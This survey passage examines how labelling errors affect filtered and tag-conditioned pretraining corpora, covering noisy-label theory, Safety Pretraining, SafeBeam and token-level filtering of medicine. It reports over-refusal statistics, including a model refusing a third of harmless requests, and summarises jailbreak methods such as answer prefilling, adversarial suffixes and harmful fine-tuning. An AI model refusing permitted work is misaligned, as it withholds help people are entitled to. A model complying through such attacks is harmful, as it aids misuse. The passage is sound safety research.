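Each entry in the "good" column is the share times its acceptance, divided by Z. The products are 0.792, 0.030, 0.005 and 0.045, and Z is their sum, 0.872. The entry for dialect is 0.030/0.872, or 3.4%.

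The labeller labels 92% of the corpus correctly. Bad text falls from 15% of what the model learns to 5.7%, and nearly all the crude material disappears. But polite bad text rises from 5% to 5.2%, because the labeller accepts it at a rate of 0.90, above the average of 0.872. Its share of the bad text grows from a third to nine-tenths. Dialect text loses almost a third of its share, although nothing is wrong with it.

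None of this is visible in the labeller's overall accuracy. A labeller with the same 92% accuracy, but with errors spread evenly across the four kinds of text, would reduce bad text to 1.5%, about a quarter of what the original leaves, and dialect's share would rise to 5.8%. Improving the original labeller on crude text, where it is already strong, wouldn't help much. If it caught every piece, its accuracy would rise to 92.7%, but polite bad text would stay at 5.2%.

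Adding a second labeller with the same weaknesses doesn't solve the problem. When one labeller follows another, their acceptance functions multiply. If the second labeller had the same acceptance rates but made its mistakes independently, polite bad text would still be 4.8% of what the model learned, and dialect would fall to 2.1%. Real corpora often pass through several labellers. For example, most of the tagging experiments described below used FineWeb-Edu, which a labeller had already filtered.

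The effect is stronger for prompts that invite bad text. When each segment is tagged, the formula applies to whatever could follow a given prompt and becomes p(x | prompt)a(x)/Z(prompt). If people answer a prompt with crude abuse half the time and with its polite equivalent the other half, an ideal model under the "good" tag learns to express the same message in a way that the labeller accepts, giving the polite version 95% of the time and the crude one 5%.

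### Deleted text and mis-tagged text

A bad document that the labeller misses has the same effect under filtering and conditional training, because the model learns it as good text in both cases. In the example, polite bad text that the labeller accepted makes up 4.5% of the original corpus.

False alarms cause the filter to delete 40% of the dialect text, so the model can't learn any facts or expressions that appear only in the deleted text. Under conditional training, the model still trains on that text, but with the wrong tag. It can use what it learned there when it writes under the "good" tag, because it uses the same weights for both tags. But it also learns to associate dialect with the "bad" tag, since dialect makes up 15.6% of the text tagged "bad" and only 5% of the corpus.

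Conditional training also keeps all the text the labeller flagged in the training data. Without a tag, an ideal model would choose "bad" 12.8% of the time and reproduce the original corpus's mix of text. Anyone who can supply the "bad" tag gets text that is three-quarters crude abuse. This may be acceptable for preference labels, but hazard labels are meant to keep the model from knowing certain things.

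Filtering doesn't guarantee that either, even with perfect labels. Real models generalise from limited data, so they can produce things that were not in it. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, demonstrated this in an invented medical world where they knew the correct label of every sentence. Their training text described which compounds cause which outcomes. They counted a sentence as harmful only if it started from a harmful outcome and named a compound that would produce it. They removed all such sentences, trained a small model on the rest, and then taught it to refuse harmful requests.

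When they supplied the first word of the answer, the model still gave the correct harmful answer 30.6% of the time. After further training on harmless questions, it did so 43.2% of the time. The model had presumably worked backwards from sentences saying that a compound causes a condition such as heart failure. The filter had rightly kept these sentences as warnings about side effects. Removing them too brought both figures close to zero, but accuracy on legitimate questions fell from 73% to 54%.

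### The 2023 experiments

Korbak and colleagues tested their five objectives on models with 124 million parameters, each trained on 3.32 billion tokens. Minder and colleagues used about 150 times as much text in 2026, so these results are mainly of historical interest. Each of the three tasks had an automatic scorer. Detoxify, a classifier trained on online comments, scored toxicity. Scrubadub, which combines pattern matching with a program that recognises names, detected personal information. For Python code, a checker counted departures from PEP8, the language's official style guide.

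These scorers show how an acceptance function can differ from human preference. Scrubadub's name recogniser flags people, places and organisations, so a sentence about Napoleon's march on Moscow can count as a leak of personal information. The style checker scored each line of code separately, although whether a line breaks the rules can depend on the lines before it. Code that follows the style rules can also be incorrect.

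Conditional training gave the best results overall. The researchers generated 4,096 short samples from each model and averaged their toxicity scores. The average was 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 after conditional training, about thirteen times lower. In all three tasks, however, the scorer that supplied the training labels also graded the outputs. The results therefore show how well the models learned the scorer's criteria, but people might have judged the samples differently.

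Filtering was either the best or the second-best method at reducing unwanted text, but for personal information and code it reduced general ability more than any other method did. Korbak and colleagues measured general ability by how far a model's predictions differed from those of GPT-3 or, for code, a related model. Given the same units of text, an ideal model would learn the same thing from filtering as from conditional training, so limited data probably explains part of the loss. The filtered models had to repeat the remaining documents several times to train on the same number of tokens. However, filtering did at least as well as conditional training on a test of whether the model's code worked.

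The two weighted objectives scored only slightly better than ordinary pretraining and considerably reduced the model's ability. Unlikelihood training worked well against toxicity but did little to reduce personal information in the model's output or improve its code style.

The researchers then had another language model search for prompts that would bring out bad behaviour. After ten rounds, the conditionally trained models still scored up to ten times better than the ordinary ones on toxicity and personal information, but all the models' scores were still getting worse, with no sign of levelling off. The timing of the tags also mattered. The final score for personal information was 0.0013 with tags from the beginning of training and 0.0018 with tags only in the second half.

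### Safety Pretraining

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used labels to train much larger models, with 1.7 billion parameters, and for more than tagging. GPT-4o-mini rated a sample of web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe), and the researchers trained a small classifier on its ratings. They also had a 7-billion-parameter language model score the pages using the same instructions. They gave each document the higher of its two scores to let through as little unsafe text as possible.

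Another language model rewrote documents scoring 1 to 3 in formats such as podcast scripts and classroom lectures, keeping the facts but explaining the dangers. It turned documents scoring 4 or 5 into conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, then rewrote those conversations as moral lessons.

The researchers also inserted a warning tag at random into about 5% of the positions in unsafe text, and never into safe text. When the model writes, a method called SafeBeam takes several possible continuations at each step and estimates how likely the tag is to come next after each one. It discards the riskier half and keeps the most probable of the rest. The labeller's judgement therefore affects the output a second time, through the model's estimate of where the labeller would have put a tag.

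The table shows how often the finished models complied with harmful requests.

| Training | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Unaltered web data | 38.8% |
| Only documents with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, plus rewritten documents | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 23.0% |
| All of these, with warning tags and SafeBeam | 8.3% |

The paper's abstract reports an overall drop in attack success from 38.8% to 8.4%. The researchers measured this in models they had first taught to refuse harmful requests and then trained further on maths problems, which tends to weaken safety training. Before the maths training, attack success was below 2% even for the model trained on unaltered data, so the benefit is mostly that refusals last better. Tagging has to start in pretraining to have this effect. When Maini and colleagues introduced the tags only during instruction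 training, attack success after the maths training was about 30%.

Training on safe documents alone made the models slightly less safe. Maini and colleagues think that a model that has never seen unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. This fits the formula, because the filter removes text like harmful requests, leaving very little training data that shows what could follow them. The difference was only five percentage points, but a follow-up by some of the same researchers found a similar effect. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compared four training schedules and found that, with ordinary sampling, the one with only safe data produced the least safe model before instruction training.

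Maini and colleagues traded precision for high recall, as the error counts in their appendix show. Among about 3,000 test documents, their combined labeller gave a score of 1 or more to 95% of those that GPT-4o-mini had rated 1 or higher, but also to 26% of those it had rated 0. As a result, about six in ten flagged documents were safe by GPT-4o-mini's rating. The labeller also missed some serious cases, giving a score of 0 to two of the 38 documents that GPT-4o-mini had put at level 5.

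Some of the candidate labellers made stranger mistakes. One gave a page about a student's robotic sunglasses a 4 for suggesting self-harm and possible radiation exposure, and another rated Christmas worksheets for small children a 3 for illegal activity. A false alarm does less harm in this design than under plain filtering, since the model usually gets a rewritten version of the page, but the rewrite may surround a harmless subject with warnings.

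Recall also depended on the kind of text. Maini and colleagues released a larger version of the classifier in their combined labeller, and it caught 89% of unsafe documents in their own test. It caught 70% when Li and colleagues tested it on answers written by a language model. The tests may have used different thresholds, but a labeller trained mostly on web pages could easily miss harmful content in other kinds of text.

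Minder and colleagues found that the finished model refused 33.2% of harmless requests, about twice as many as their own models did, though Maini and colleagues found no excessive refusal in their own test. Li and colleagues saw the model refuse to plan a trip to Japan in Shakespearean style. False alarms in the pretraining labels could cause such refusals, but they are probably not the main cause. When Minder and colleagues gave the same pretrained model their own instruction training instead, refusals fell to 17.3%, but attacks also succeeded more often.

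### Tagging in 2026

Sam and colleagues varied when the rewritten documents, refusals and tags entered a training run of 600 billion tokens. They introduced them at the start, or after 20% or 60% of the run, with only safe text before that. With SafeBeam, attack success was generally lowest when the tags were there from the start. An exception was attacks that used adversarial suffixes, strings of text that an algorithm optimises to make a model comply. Against these, SafeBeam did best with a later start. With ordinary sampling, a later start often worked better. Safe and unsafe text were easiest to separate in the internal activity of models trained with the tags from the start. The schedules also differed in how much safety data the models saw, which makes the effect of timing harder to isolate.

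Li and colleagues criticise placing the warning tags at random, because a tag can appear before the unsafe passage it refers to. Instead, they used a 0.6-billion-parameter model to judge each passage of up to 100 words "safe" or "unsafe", and put the verdict after the passage. An unsafe verdict came with a category and an end-of-text marker, so the model trained on this text learned to stop writing once it judged its own output unsafe.

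When the tag comes after the text, the objective splits into log π(x) + log π(c | x). The model learns the corpus as it is, along with a copy of the labeller. If the model is ideal, it gives a "safe" verdict after x with probability exactly a(x), the probability that the labeller accepts x. Because the model stops after an unsafe verdict, the passages it continues past are again those the labeller would have accepted.

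In the main experiment, which used 1.7-billion-parameter models and 100 billion tokens, the trained model's recall was close to its labeller's. The model recognised 91.2% of unsafe answers on a set of benchmarks, and the labeller recognised 91.3%. A model trained on verdicts only after pretraining recognised 80.4%. The formula predicts this similarity in recall, but the similarity doesn't prove that the model and its labeller miss the same answers.

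The verdicts made the model much harder to attack. When the researchers supplied the first 20 characters of a harmful answer, the ordinary model complied 64% of the time. The rate fell to 18% with verdicts only after pretraining, and to 7% with verdicts throughout. Verdicts in pretraining alone didn't help against this attack (65%), so the later training has to use the same format. People who control the model can also remove this resistance through fine-tuning. Training on harmful examples without the researchers' protective measures raised attack success from 7% to 79.5%.

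*Introspective X Training* (2026) goes beyond two tags by conditioning models on one of five quality labels or on a written critique. To generate text, the user supplies the best label or a description of high-quality output. In the critique version, a language model also writes that description, so machine judgement defines both the labels and the goal. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) describes a related method in which a judge model assesses the text that the model being trained generates during pretraining, for quality, factual accuracy or safety.

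In *Steerable by Design* (2026), Castillo, Liu and colleagues replaced the two tags with 844 labels for features of the text. They got the labels by running the corpus through another language model and recording which recurring patterns appeared in its internal activity. GPT-5.6 Luna judged which patterns were clear enough to keep. The 3-billion-parameter model trained with these labels followed them more strongly than comparable open models followed prompts, and it was harder to divert with adversarial prompts.

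They explain the advantage of a label with a short formula. If f is the kind of text, an ordinary model predicts the next token as

p(next | context) = Σ_f p(next | context, f) p(f | context)

A model that doesn't receive f as a separate input has to infer it from the context, so whoever writes the context can change what it infers. A few sentences in the style of Reddit can be enough to make the model continue like Reddit.

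A model will learn to rely on a label if the label helps it predict the text that follows. Labels can reduce its average loss by at most I(Y; F | C), the information that the label F gives about the coming text Y beyond what the context C already gives. A label chosen by coin toss gives none, so an ideal model would ignore it. But if a labeller regularly tags dialect as "bad", the tag helps predict dialect, and a model can lower its loss by learning that mistake just as it can by learning the correct labels.

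## Random label errors: what the theory of noisy labels guarantees

A model can learn a labeller's mistakes only if they follow a pattern. When the mistakes are random, theory going back to the 1980s shows that a learner can often recover the right answers despite them, given enough labels. Nearly all of this theory is about classifiers, so it applies more directly to the labeller, which learns from an annotator model's imperfect labels, than to the language model, which learns from text the labeller has selected or tagged.

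### Learning from random flips

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, used the example of a customs official learning to recognise smugglers on sight. The official starts with N candidate rules, one of them correct, and sees a series of travellers along with the result of searching each one. If the results are all correct, the official can strike out any rule that contradicts one of them. But a single wrong result can eliminate the correct rule.

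Angluin and Laird assumed that each result is wrong with the same probability η, independently of the others, and that η is below one half. The official now picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest results. Suppose a rule is wrong about a share d of travellers. It disagrees with a result when exactly one of the two is wrong, so its expected rate of disagreement is

d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + (1 − 2η)d

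The correct rule has d = 0 and disagrees with the noisy labels at the rate η. Any other rule disagrees more often, by an amount proportional to its own error. Random flips therefore shrink the differences between rules but don't change their order. Diochnos (2026) points out in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* that the order holds even if none of the candidate rules is fully correct.

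Smaller differences take more examples to detect. The number needed grows with the inverse square of the difference, and the flips have multiplied every difference by 1 − 2η. In Diochnos's version of the theorem, the chosen rule has an error below τ with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of examples is at least

m = 2 ln(2N/δ) / (τ²(1 − 2η)²)

With η = 0.2, (1 − 2η)² is 0.36, so the bound is about 2.8 times as high as with η = 0. It is 25 times as high with η = 0.4 and 2,500 times as high with η = 0.49. At η = 0.5, the labels carry no information. Better proofs can't remove this factor, because *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) proves a lower bound that also contains 1/(1 − 2η)², even for learners that run on quantum computers.

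FineWeb-Edu's labeller learned from 410,000 pages scored by an annotator model. If those scores were turned into yes-or-no labels and a fifth of the labels were flipped at random, the pages would be about as useful for training as 148,000 correctly labelled ones. The theoretical result is reassuring because a developer could make up for the loss by paying to have the annotator model score more pages.

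The theorem shows that the data contain enough information to identify the best rule, but not that the rule can be found in practice. Angluin and Laird proved that minimising disagreements with the labels can be computationally intractable, even for very simple kinds of rule. Training a neural network doesn't search through all possible rules, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will find the best one.

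### Different error rates for the two classes

Annotators are often better at recognising one class than the other. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) gives each class its own error rate. Here, ρ₊ is the share of hazardous documents labelled "acceptable", and ρ₋ is the share of acceptable documents labelled "hazardous". The two rates must add up to less than one.

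Unequal rates move the threshold. Suppose a classifier learns the noisy labels perfectly and flags every document that is more likely than not to carry the label "hazardous". It then flags the documents whose true probability of being hazardous is above

(1/2 − ρ₋) / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)

If the annotator misses half of the hazardous documents and raises no false alarms, this comes to 0.5/0.5, or 1. The classifier will flag almost nothing, and more data of the same kind won't help. Lowering the threshold on the noisy probability from 50% to (1 − ρ₊ + ρ₋)/2, which is 25% here, fixes the problem. So does giving errors on documents labelled "hazardous" three times as much weight in training.

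Natarajan and colleagues also showed how to correct the loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce. Let ℓ(y) be the classifier's loss on a document if its label is y, let y′ be the other label, and let ρ(y) be the error rate for documents whose true class is y. The corrected loss is

ℓ̃(y) = [(1 − ρ(y′)) ℓ(y) − ρ(y) ℓ(y′)] / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)

Suppose that 10% of good documents and 20% of bad ones have the wrong label. For a document labelled "good", the corrected loss is [0.8ℓ(good) − 0.1ℓ(bad)]/0.7. For one labelled "bad", it is [0.9ℓ(bad) − 0.2ℓ(good)]/0.7. A truly good document gets the first loss 90% of the time and the second 10% of the time. The ℓ(bad) terms cancel, and the average is exactly ℓ(good). The classifier therefore trains, on average, as if every label were correct. But dividing by 0.7 also magnifies chance variation, and this effect grows as the sum of the two error rates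 approaches one.

In one of their tests, on an artificial dataset with 40% of the labels corrupted, these methods achieved over 88% accuracy. In 2017, Patrini and colleagues described two corrections for any number of classes. Both use a table T, where Tᵢⱼ is the probability that a document of class i carries the label j. Their backward correction is the same as the corrected loss above, according to *Learning from Noisy Labels with No Change to the Training Process*. Their forward correction changes the predictions instead. The classifier predicts the true class, and the training program converts this into a prediction of the noisy label:

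p(label j | x) = Σᵢ Tᵢⱼ p(class i | x)

It then compares the result with the document's assigned label. Both corrections need the error rates, and *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) calls this requirement the bottleneck in using such methods.

The requirement doesn't matter for many labellers, because developers use their scores only to rank documents. Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2013) proved in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* that class-dependent flips leave the ideal ranking unchanged. Any cut-off on the true ratio of probabilities for the two classes corresponds to some cut-off on the noisy ratio. *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (2015) shows that a learner can maximise AUC without knowing the error rates. With enough training data, a developer who keeps the highest-scoring tenth of a corpus would therefore keep the same documents as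 if the labels had been clean.

### Errors that depend on the text

These guarantees fail if the labels on some kinds of text are wrong more than half the time. Angluin and Laird gave a small example. Suppose all documents belong to the class being sought, and 10% are kind A and 90% are kind B. The labels are wrong 60% of the time for A and 48% of the time for B, or 49.2% of the time overall. The correct rule accepts both kinds, so it disagrees with all of the wrong labels. A rule that accepts only B disagrees with 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 48%, or 47.2%, of the labels. The learner will choose this wrong rule because it disagrees with fewer labels, and more examples will make that choice more certain.

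If the labeller's error rate is below one half on every kind of text, the correct rule still has the fewest expected disagreements with the labels, even if the rate varies from text to text. Diochnos calls this condition Massart noise. In the earlier example with four kinds of text, the labeller wrongly rejected 40% of the good dialect text and wrongly accepted 90% of the polite bad text. A new classifier trained on these labels that could distinguish only the four kinds would give each kind its most common label. It would accept all of the good dialect text, which corrects the first error, and all of the polite bad text, which raises the second error rate from 90% to 100%.

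A real classifier can distinguish finer differences. Most labellers give the same text the same score every time, so the chance of a wrong label on any particular text is either zero or one. Their errors are effectively random only for a learner that can't find the pattern. A small labeller trained on a large annotator model's labels may miss many of the annotator's quirks and average them out. This may be why Essential AI's small labeller agreed with the reference labels on technical correctness more often than its annotator did. A large language model trained on the labeller's output can represent much subtler patterns than the labeller can, so it may learn the labeller's errors instead of averaging them out.

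In the worst case, an adversary sees all the examples and chooses a fraction η of the labels to change. The adversary could relabel every document on one subject and no others, and the learner couldn't detect it. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (2026) gives an algorithm for this setting with error guaranteed to be at most (1 + α)η + ε. More data can make α and ε small, but the bound stays above η. If the labels are instead flipped at random, enough data can bring the error close to zero.

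In principle, the corrected loss also works for errors that depend on the text. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) derives a general version that includes Natarajan and colleagues' formula as a special case. But this version needs the error rates for each text, and the correction in *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) likewise uses a separate table T(x) for each input x. A developer who knew how likely the labeller was to be wrong about each document could fix the labels instead.

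### What neural networks do with wrong labels

Two results from 2017 seem to conflict. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang et al.) showed that large image networks can fit a training set whose labels are completely random, so they can memorise any number of mistakes. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick et al.) reported that networks trained to recognise handwritten digits still got more than 90% of the test images right when the training set had 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one.

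In the second result, the random labels are spread evenly over ten digits, so about 10.9% of the images of a 7 carry the label 7, and about 9.9% carry each of the other labels. The right label is still the most common one, and with more than two classes, a network can learn it even without a majority. Whether the network learns the common pattern or memorises the exceptions depends partly on how much data it has and how many times it trains on each example.

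Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, fine-tuned Laya, a 395-million-parameter encoder, on 2,818 examples written and labelled by the language model Qwen3.8-27B. Laya reads a message and a question with a fixed set of answers, such as which department should handle a support ticket. They tested it on 1,065 other examples from the same source, then repeated the training with some of the labels changed.

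In the random condition, every wrong answer was equally likely to be the new label. In the confusable condition, each right answer was always replaced with the wrong answer that models trained on clean labels were most likely to confuse it with. For instance, questions about logging in were labeled as questions about passwords. Khan and Misri also trained a simple classifier based on the frequencies of words and letter sequences.

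| Changed labels | Accuracy of encoder | Accuracy of simple classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | 85.9% |
| 10% random | 86.7% | 82.8% |
| 20% random | 83.5% | 79.1% |
| 40% random | 78.1% | 66.4% |
| 20% confusable | 79.4% | 75.8% |

Changing 20% of the labels at random lowered the encoder's score by 3.4 points, and changing 20% to the confusable answer lowered it by 7.4. Khan and Misri estimate that the full set with 20% random changes was as useful as about 1,098 clean examples, or 39% of its size. The theoretical figure for two classes is 36%, but the similarity may be a coincidence, since many of the questions had more than two answers. With 20% confusable changes, the full set was only as useful as 455 clean examples.

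Strictly speaking, the confusable changes are random errors too, because every message with the same right answer had the same chance of a wrong label. The right label also remained the most common one, so with unlimited data neither kind should have done any harm. The random changes did less damage when there was more data, lowering the score by 5.6 points with half the examples and 3.4 with all of them. The confusable changes did more damage partly because they all favoured the same wrong answer. If 20% of the labels are changed on a question with twelve answers, random changes give each wrong answer less than 2% of the labels, but confusable changes give one of them the full 20%. The similarity of the two answers may have added to the damage. Khan and Misri did not test changes to a fixed but unrelated answer, which would have separated the two effects.

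The comparison rests on one training run per condition. The researchers also used the test examples to work out which answers were confusable, which may exaggerate the difference. Still, the simple classifier also lost more with confusable changes than with random ones (35.1 points against 19.5 at 40%).

Wrong labels also made the encoder underconfident. When it was trained on clean labels, its average confidence was 6.6 points higher than its accuracy, but when 20% of the labels were randomly changed, its average confidence was 12.3 points lower than its accuracy. Some of this shift comes from the calibration step, which used labels with the same errors. A labeller whose confidence shifted this way could pass a very different amount of text at the same threshold, even if its ranking of documents had hardly changed.

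Real errors by people and language models appear to be harder to handle than simulated ones. Khan and Misri cite *NoiseBench* (2024), by Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik, which compared the two kinds of error in the task of finding names in text. The real errors, including those of language models, were considerably harder to learn from, and methods designed to resist noise fell well short of what was possible. Khan and Misri also cite a 2025 paper by Ye and colleagues that proposes refining a language model's labels using the labels of similar texts, and reports an average gain of about seven points for a small classifier.

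Another approach is to find and delete the mislabeled examples. Shevchenko and Bruches tested a method called confident learning on three Russian datasets in *Data Filtering Methods for Training Language Models* (2026). This method splits the data into parts, trains a model on all but one part, and checks the model's predictions on the part left out. If the model confidently predicts a different class from the label, the label is suspect.

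Deleting the suspect 3.75% of the largest dataset's 49,123 training examples made almost no difference. Deleting 18% of the middle dataset's 8,524 examples reduced the F1 score from 0.664 to 0.626. The score improved only on the smallest dataset, which has 2,337 training examples, rising from 0.644 to 0.658 after the method deleted more than a third of them. That dataset has only about 290 test examples, so a handful of answers could account for the gain. Deleting the same number of training examples at random lowered the score to 0.523, so the examples the method deleted were clearly less useful than randomly chosen ones.

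In the middle dataset, 1,289 of the 1,567 examples the method deleted came from the less common class, unacceptable sentences. This shows a danger for rare classes, because a model trained on few examples of a class tends to give that class's labels low probability, even when they are right. The method also can't detect a mistake that the annotator makes consistently, because a model trained on the other parts of the data will have learned the same mistake.

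### Combining several labellers

If labellers make independent mistakes, a developer can estimate how accurate they are without knowing any of the right answers. Dawid and Skene published a method for doing this in 1979, using the example of several doctors assessing the same patients. Their algorithm starts with a guess at the true answers, uses it to estimate each doctor's error rates, uses those to improve the guess, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. Data programming, which Ratner and colleagues introduced in 2016, applies the idea to labelling text. Users write many short, unreliable rules, such as "flag any page that contains this phrase". A statistical model estimates each rule's accuracy from how often the rules agree, and combines their votes into a probability for each document. A classifier then learns from these probabilities.

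The simplest case uses three labellers, each equally accurate on both classes. For labeller i, let aᵢ be the share of its labels that are right minus the share that are wrong. For labellers i and j, let cᵢⱼ be the share of documents on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree. If their errors are independent, then cᵢⱼ = aᵢaⱼ, and so

a₁ = √(c₁₂ c₁₃ / c₂₃)

Suppose each labeller is right 80% of the time, so each a is 0.6. Any two of them agree on 68% of documents, so each c is 0.36. The formula recovers a₁ = 0.6, or 80% accuracy, from the agreement rates alone. A majority vote of the three is right 89.6% of the time.

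Now suppose that labellers 1 and 2 make exactly the same mistakes, while labeller 3 is still independent and all three are still right 80% of the time. Labellers 1 and 2 always agree, so c₁₂ = 1, and the other two values stay at 0.36. The formula then gives a₁ = a₂ = 1, so labellers 1 and 2 both appear perfect. For labeller 3 it gives 0.36, or 68% accuracy. The majority label always matches labellers 1 and 2, so it is right only 80% of the time, and the method underestimates the accuracy of labeller 3, the only labeller whose labels could reveal the mistakes that the other two share.

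Data programming lets users specify which rules depend on each other, but these dependencies are hard to know when the labelers are language models. Models from different companies learn from much of the same web text, and some learn from each other's output, so they probably share many errors. Asking the same model several times helps even less, because it removes only the errors that vary from one answer to the next.

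Khan and Misri's data give some idea of what such checks miss. Qwen3.8-27B wrote each message to fit a chosen answer, then answered the question without seeing the chosen answer. Khan and Misri kept only the messages for which the two answers matched. As they point out, this can't remove a mistake that the model makes both times. A model from a different family disagreed with 3.5% of the test-message labels that had passed the check. In 11 to 16 of the 33 disagreements on multiple-choice questions, depending on how strict the comparison was, the second model chose the confusable answer. Random choice would have given about nine. The disagreements seem to involve confusable answers more often than chance would predict, but there are too few to be sure.

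### Recovering good text from noisy tags

The theorems about classifiers don't apply directly once the labels are used to select or tag a pretraining corpus. Angluin and Laird assumed that the examples come from a reliable process and that a separate, noisy process labels them. In filtering, the noisy labels determine which examples the model sees.

If a fifth of the labels are wrong at random, a classifier trained on them can still be right every time, because it gives the more likely answer. But an ideal language model reproduces the mix of text tagged "good", so if a fifth of that text is bad, a fifth of what it writes under that tag will be bad too, however much data it has.

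Random errors do leave a way to undo the mixing. Let G(x) be the distribution of truly good text and B(x) that of truly bad text. Let ε₀ be the bad share of the text under the "good" tag, and ε₁ the good share of the text under the "bad" tag. If the labeller's errors are random within each class, the bad text under the "good" tag is a fair sample of all bad text, and likewise for the good text under the "bad" tag. The model therefore learns two mixtures:

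p(x | tag good) = (1 − ε₀) G(x) + ε₀ B(x)

p(x | tag bad) = ε₁ G(x) + (1 − ε₁) B(x)

Multiplying the first equation by (1 − ε₁) and the second by ε₀, then subtracting, removes B(x). What remains on the right is (1 − ε₀)(1 − ε₁) − ε₀ε₁ times G(x), and this factor simplifies to 1 − ε₀ − ε₁. So

G(x) = [(1 − ε₁) p(x | tag good) − ε₀ p(x | tag bad)] / (1 − ε₀ − ε₁)

This correction is an exception to the rule that a model can't do better than its labeller's acceptance function. It requires ε₀ + ε₁ to be less than one and becomes unstable as the sum approaches one. It also requires a model of the text tagged "bad", so it can work with conditional training but not with filtering.

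The earlier example shows what happens when errors are systematic. Its labeller had error rates of ε₀ = 5.7% and ε₁ = 21.9%, and the table applies the formula with these rates.

| Kind of text | Share under "good" tag | Share after correction | Share of truly good text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary good | 90.8% | 97.5% | 94.1% |
| Good, in dialect | 3.4% | 2.5% | 5.9% |
| Crude bad | 0.6% | −5.3% | 0% |
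| Polite bad | 5.2% | 5.3% | 0% |

The correction assumes that the bad text tagged "good" resembles the text tagged "bad", which is mostly crude. It therefore subtracts far too much crude text, giving an impossible negative share, and leaves the polite bad text in place. Because dialect is common in the text tagged "bad", the correction also lowers the share of dialect, which was already too low. With the labeller that had the same overall accuracy but spread its errors evenly, the formula would recover the right-hand column exactly.

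Even if the errors are random, the developer has to know ε₀ and ε₁. The first is the share of missed documents in the kept text, which is hard to measure by audit when bad text is rare. The developer also can't infer the rates from the tagged text alone. Blanchard and colleagues show that many combinations of rates and distributions fit the same data, including the one in which every tag is right.

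The error rates have a unique solution under the assumption that neither class contains a hidden portion of the other. This roughly means that some kind of text appears only in the bad class and another kind only in the good class. Any purely bad text tagged "good" must then be mislabeled. Its frequency under the "good" tag divided by its frequency under the "bad" tag equals ε₀/(1 − ε₁), the lowest such ratio for any text. The opposite ratio for purely good text equals ε₁/(1 − ε₀), and solving the two equations gives both error rates. *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting* (2014) similarly estimates an error rate from the lowest probability that a trained classifier gives to a label.

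Blanchard and colleagues developed their method partly for a detector that distinguishes neutrons from gamma rays. Physicists can't get a pure sample of either, but a stray gamma ray in a neutron sample is much like any other gamma ray. The text a labeller gets wrong is less representative of its class. In the four-kinds example, the lowest ratio is 0.0077, for crude text, and the lowest opposite ratio is 0.069, for ordinary good text. Solving for the rates gives ε₀ = 0.7%, but the true figure is 5.7%. The method underestimates the bad text by a factor of eight because it measures the labeller's errors on the kind of bad text that the labeller catches best.

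Researchers have applied such corrections to image generators. *Robustness of Conditional GANs to Noisy Labels* (2018) proves that, under certain conditions, a type of generator can recover the clean distribution if the developer knows the error rates. *Label-Noise Robust Diffusion Models* (Na, Kim and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image in many small steps. *DELTA* (2025), a method for diffusion models with weak labels, estimates the error rates from the data, but when the labels are noisy, it still assumes that the errors depend only on the true class.

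Na and colleagues found a complication that would affect language models too. They proved that a diffusion model can't recover the clean distribution if it uses the overall error rates as fixed weights at every step. The right weights are the probabilities of each true class given both the label and the partly finished image. A language model also builds its output in steps. Under the "good" tag, its prediction of the next token is

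p(next | context, tag good) = Σ_y P(class y | context, tag good) p(next | context, class y)

The first factor changes as the text grows. At the start of a document it is close to the overall rates, but after a few sentences of a calmly worded argument for denying people medical care, the class is almost certainly bad, whatever the tag. The formula for G(x) holds for complete texts, so a developer who applied the same ε₀ and ε₁ to every token would get the wrong distribution even if the labeller's errors were random.

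## Experiments with mislabelled training text

The theory of noisy labels covers how many extra examples a classifier needs to overcome random errors, but not how much a language model learns from mislabelled text. To measure this, researchers choose a subject the model should not learn. They call text on that subject the forget set and all other text the retain set. They then train models on text with labelling errors, often adding the errors themselves, and test what the models know about each set.

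### Filtering out medicine, token by token

Neil Rathi and Alec Radford ran several experiments of this kind for *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu. Their forget set was medicine, which stood in for a hazardous subject because the models they had the budget to train would perform too poorly on real hazards for a filter to make a visible difference.

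Most filters delete whole documents, but Rathi and Radford labelled individual tokens because medical text is scattered across the corpus. According to their labeller, about 23% of documents had no medical tokens. In the documents that a document-level labeller flagged, about half of the tokens weren't medical. Deleting whole documents therefore discards a lot of acceptable text and still leaves medical sentences in the corpus.

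Token labels are scarce, so the researchers generated them automatically. They ran text through Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, and used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity down into thousands of recurring patterns. One version of Claude described what each pattern responded to, and another picked out the medical ones, which left 600 after a quality check. A token counted as medical if at least two of these patterns were active on it at four standard deviations above their average. The label then spread to neighbouring tokens on which at least one of the patterns was active, so that all of "insert the catheter" counts as medical, not only the last word.

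They then trained a small labeller on 8.2 million of the labelled tokens. Its 224-million-parameter network reads text in both directions, since the meaning of a word such as "virus" can depend on what comes after it. On web pages it reached an F1 of 0.894, and its labels matched the automatic labels on about 89% of tokens. The automatic labels contain systematic mistakes, so the other 11% probably includes some tokens that the labeller got right.

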